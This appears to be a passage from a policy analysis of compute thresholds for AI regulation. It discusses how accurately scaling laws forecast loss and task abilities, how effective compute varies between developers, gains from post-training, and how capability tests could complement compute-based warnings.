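*Universal scaling law* (2026) similarly forecasts the final loss of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The forecast extrapolates about 130-fold in compute and comes within 0.3 per cent of the actual loss. This was easier than Marin's forecast because the fit included three early measurements from the large run as well as results from the smaller models.

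We can convert that error into compute, because Microsoft published the curve for its own models:

L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^(−0.177)

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the loss is 0.822, of which 0.126 is avoidable. An error of 0.3 per cent in the loss is about 0.0025, or 2 per cent of the avoidable part. Dividing 2 per cent by the exponent of 0.177 gives a difference of about 12 per cent in compute. For Marin's model, the Chinchilla formula gives about 11 per cent. In the MMLU-Pro study, by comparison, a recipe one standard deviation above the average is 4.3 times as efficient.

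Some forecasts are less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used DeepMind's Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the loss of the larger ones. The average error was 1.3 per cent with an ordinary power law and 0.8 per cent with a more flexible curve. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small error in the curve's exponent causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the logarithm of how far the developer extrapolates. Changing the data or the optimiser partway through scaling up can also shift the whole curve.

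Careful tuning of the small models seems to be essential. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on larger models. They could not see a reliable trend when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models are harder to tune, so a developer that rushes the tuning may conclude that its recipe scales unpredictably when the small models were badly trained.

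### From loss to abilities

Safety tests measure what a model can do, not its loss. A developer may know that its next model will predict text 3 per cent better and still not know whether the model could plan a cyberattack.

Much of the early evidence about tasks mixes these two problems. Owen (2024) studied how benchmark scores grow with scale across many open models. Gadre and colleagues point out that the study did not control for architecture, training code, optimiser or data. Its results are therefore more relevant to a regulator comparing different companies' models than to a developer scaling one recipe.

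Gadre and colleagues held the recipe fixed, but even their forecast of average scores depended heavily on which models they included in the fit. The forecast missed a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate by 0.05 per cent, but by 10.6 per cent when they left out one 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, then examined all 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had results. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a trend, or showed no trend at all.

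The pattern arose partly because many of the tasks were too hard for such small models. On 29 of the 46 tasks, no model with 154 million parameters beat random guessing by 10 points. But the pattern also depended on how researchers ran the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved steadily in another that gave the models more answer choices.

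Researchers at Apple disagreed that task scores are unreliable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict the score directly from compute, after correcting for guessing:

−log(score) = A/C^α

They fitted A and α separately for each of twelve benchmarks, using models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The average error was 2 percentage points, but 5.6 points on GSM8K's maths problems. On a test as steep as MMLU-Pro, errors of these sizes near the middle of the scale would be equivalent to changing compute by factors of about 1.3 and 1.9.

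This is good evidence that developers can forecast skills their small models already have. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above random guessing, so their method has no data for forecasting a skill that none of the small models has yet, which is the worrying case for a warning scheme. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with 300 for the forecasts of loss.

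*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts from smaller models can be useful across a somewhat larger gap in compute. It tested forecasts of how often models solve problems when they have to write out an answer. These were useful only if the largest of the smaller models had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

Better methods may make forecasts more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from earlier training runs, and reports a 44 per cent improvement over logistic curves on 66 tasks. Noise in the benchmarks also limits how accurate forecasts can be. When Heineman and colleagues forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 30 tasks, differences in noise accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in forecasting error.

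Lourie and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the good forecasts of loss with the poor forecasts of task performance. They rely on earlier evidence that two models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, including abilities that nobody could have predicted. A developer can therefore forecast the loss a large model will reach, but may have to train a model to that loss to find out what it can do.

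The old company margins look wide enough to cover errors in loss, since an error of 12 per cent would use up only part of Anthropic's worst-case factor of 1.5. They look less adequate for a particular dangerous skill. If forecasts of that skill had a standard error of a factor of two in compute, a model trained with 1.5 times less compute than the skill was expected to need would have a 28 per cent chance of already having it.

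These forecasts also apply only while the training recipe stays the same, and frontier developers change theirs constantly. Each change requires a new estimate of effective compute.

### Does the spread matter at the frontier?

The case for compute-based warning is stronger than the first calculation suggests, because developers use different amounts of compute and Mertens and colleagues found that compute matters most at the frontier. If the largest training runs usually produce the most capable models, monitoring those runs will usually catch the first model to cross a capability threshold.

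Whether this works depends on the width of the spread and the number of smaller models. Suppose five developers train with compute C and a hundred others train with a tenth as much. With a standard deviation of 0.63, the best of the five has an average effective compute of 5.4 C, and the best of the hundred has 3.8 C, so one of the smaller developers would often be first. With a standard deviation of 0.39, the figures are 2.8 C and 0.95 C, and one of the five larger developers would usually be first.

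The narrower figure is probably closer for today's leading developers. The MMLU-Pro data include many small fine-tuned models, which are a poor guide to the training runs that thresholds are meant to cover. The factor of 41 excludes most of them, but the slope used to calculate it does not. Using the slope for major developers alone reduces the 95 per cent margin from 11 to about 8. The range among six strong open models from late 2025 suggests an even smaller spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.26 and a margin of less than 3, although six models are too few to rely on.

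However, dangerous capabilities are specific skills, so they may need wider margins than general knowledge, as competition mathematics does. Models might differ less in a skill that no developer trains for, but they could differ more in one that a developer targets in secret.

Second, a model can improve after its assessment. Suppose a model's training compute is one-eleventh of C, which gives it a 5 per cent chance of having the capability. If reasoning training then improves it as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, the chance rises to 48 per cent, though its actual training compute hardly changes. Heim and Koessler cited post-training gains of 5 to 20 times in 2024, which would raise the 5 per cent chance to between 30 and 66 per cent. The 0.63 does not include these gains, because the study left out reasoning models.

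The post-training objection seems more serious for current schemes. A regulator can allow for a wide spread by lowering the threshold once, but it can't know in advance how much a new technique will improve models already in use.

### What testing adds

Tests measure a model's capability directly. Suppose a good set of tests places a model on the compute scale with a standard error of a factor of two. The 95 per cent margin then falls from a factor of 11 to about 3. Taking training compute into account as well only lowers it to 2.8, so once a good test is available, compute is mainly useful for deciding which models to test and when.

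This fits Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter. Under it, a regulator can also require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold and drop them if tests show that they are unnecessary. That makes a wide margin easier to accept. With an alarm at C/11, most of the models that set it off are harmless, and a regulator can use tests to tell them apart from the rest.

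Tests of simple abilities can also help predict complicated ones. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. They fitted the relationship on models weaker than GPT-3.5, and the prediction was accurate. It didn't require GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI had not published.

A small regulator would need to test only some models. Zhang and colleagues developed a method for choosing which ones, favouring a balance between large and small training runs. They recovered nearly the same curves for the most efficient models with about 20 per cent of the full testing budget, and 5 per cent was enough on two benchmarks. The method would help a regulator keep its threshold up to date, though it could still miss a single unusual model.

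Testing needs its own margin, because a model may be capable of more than it shows in a first test. A margin of 3 would be too small to cover a later tenfold gain from post-training. Testers can reduce this risk by fine-tuning the model on the skill they are testing and giving it tools and time to think. They would also need to test again when a new technique appears, even if nobody has trained a larger model.
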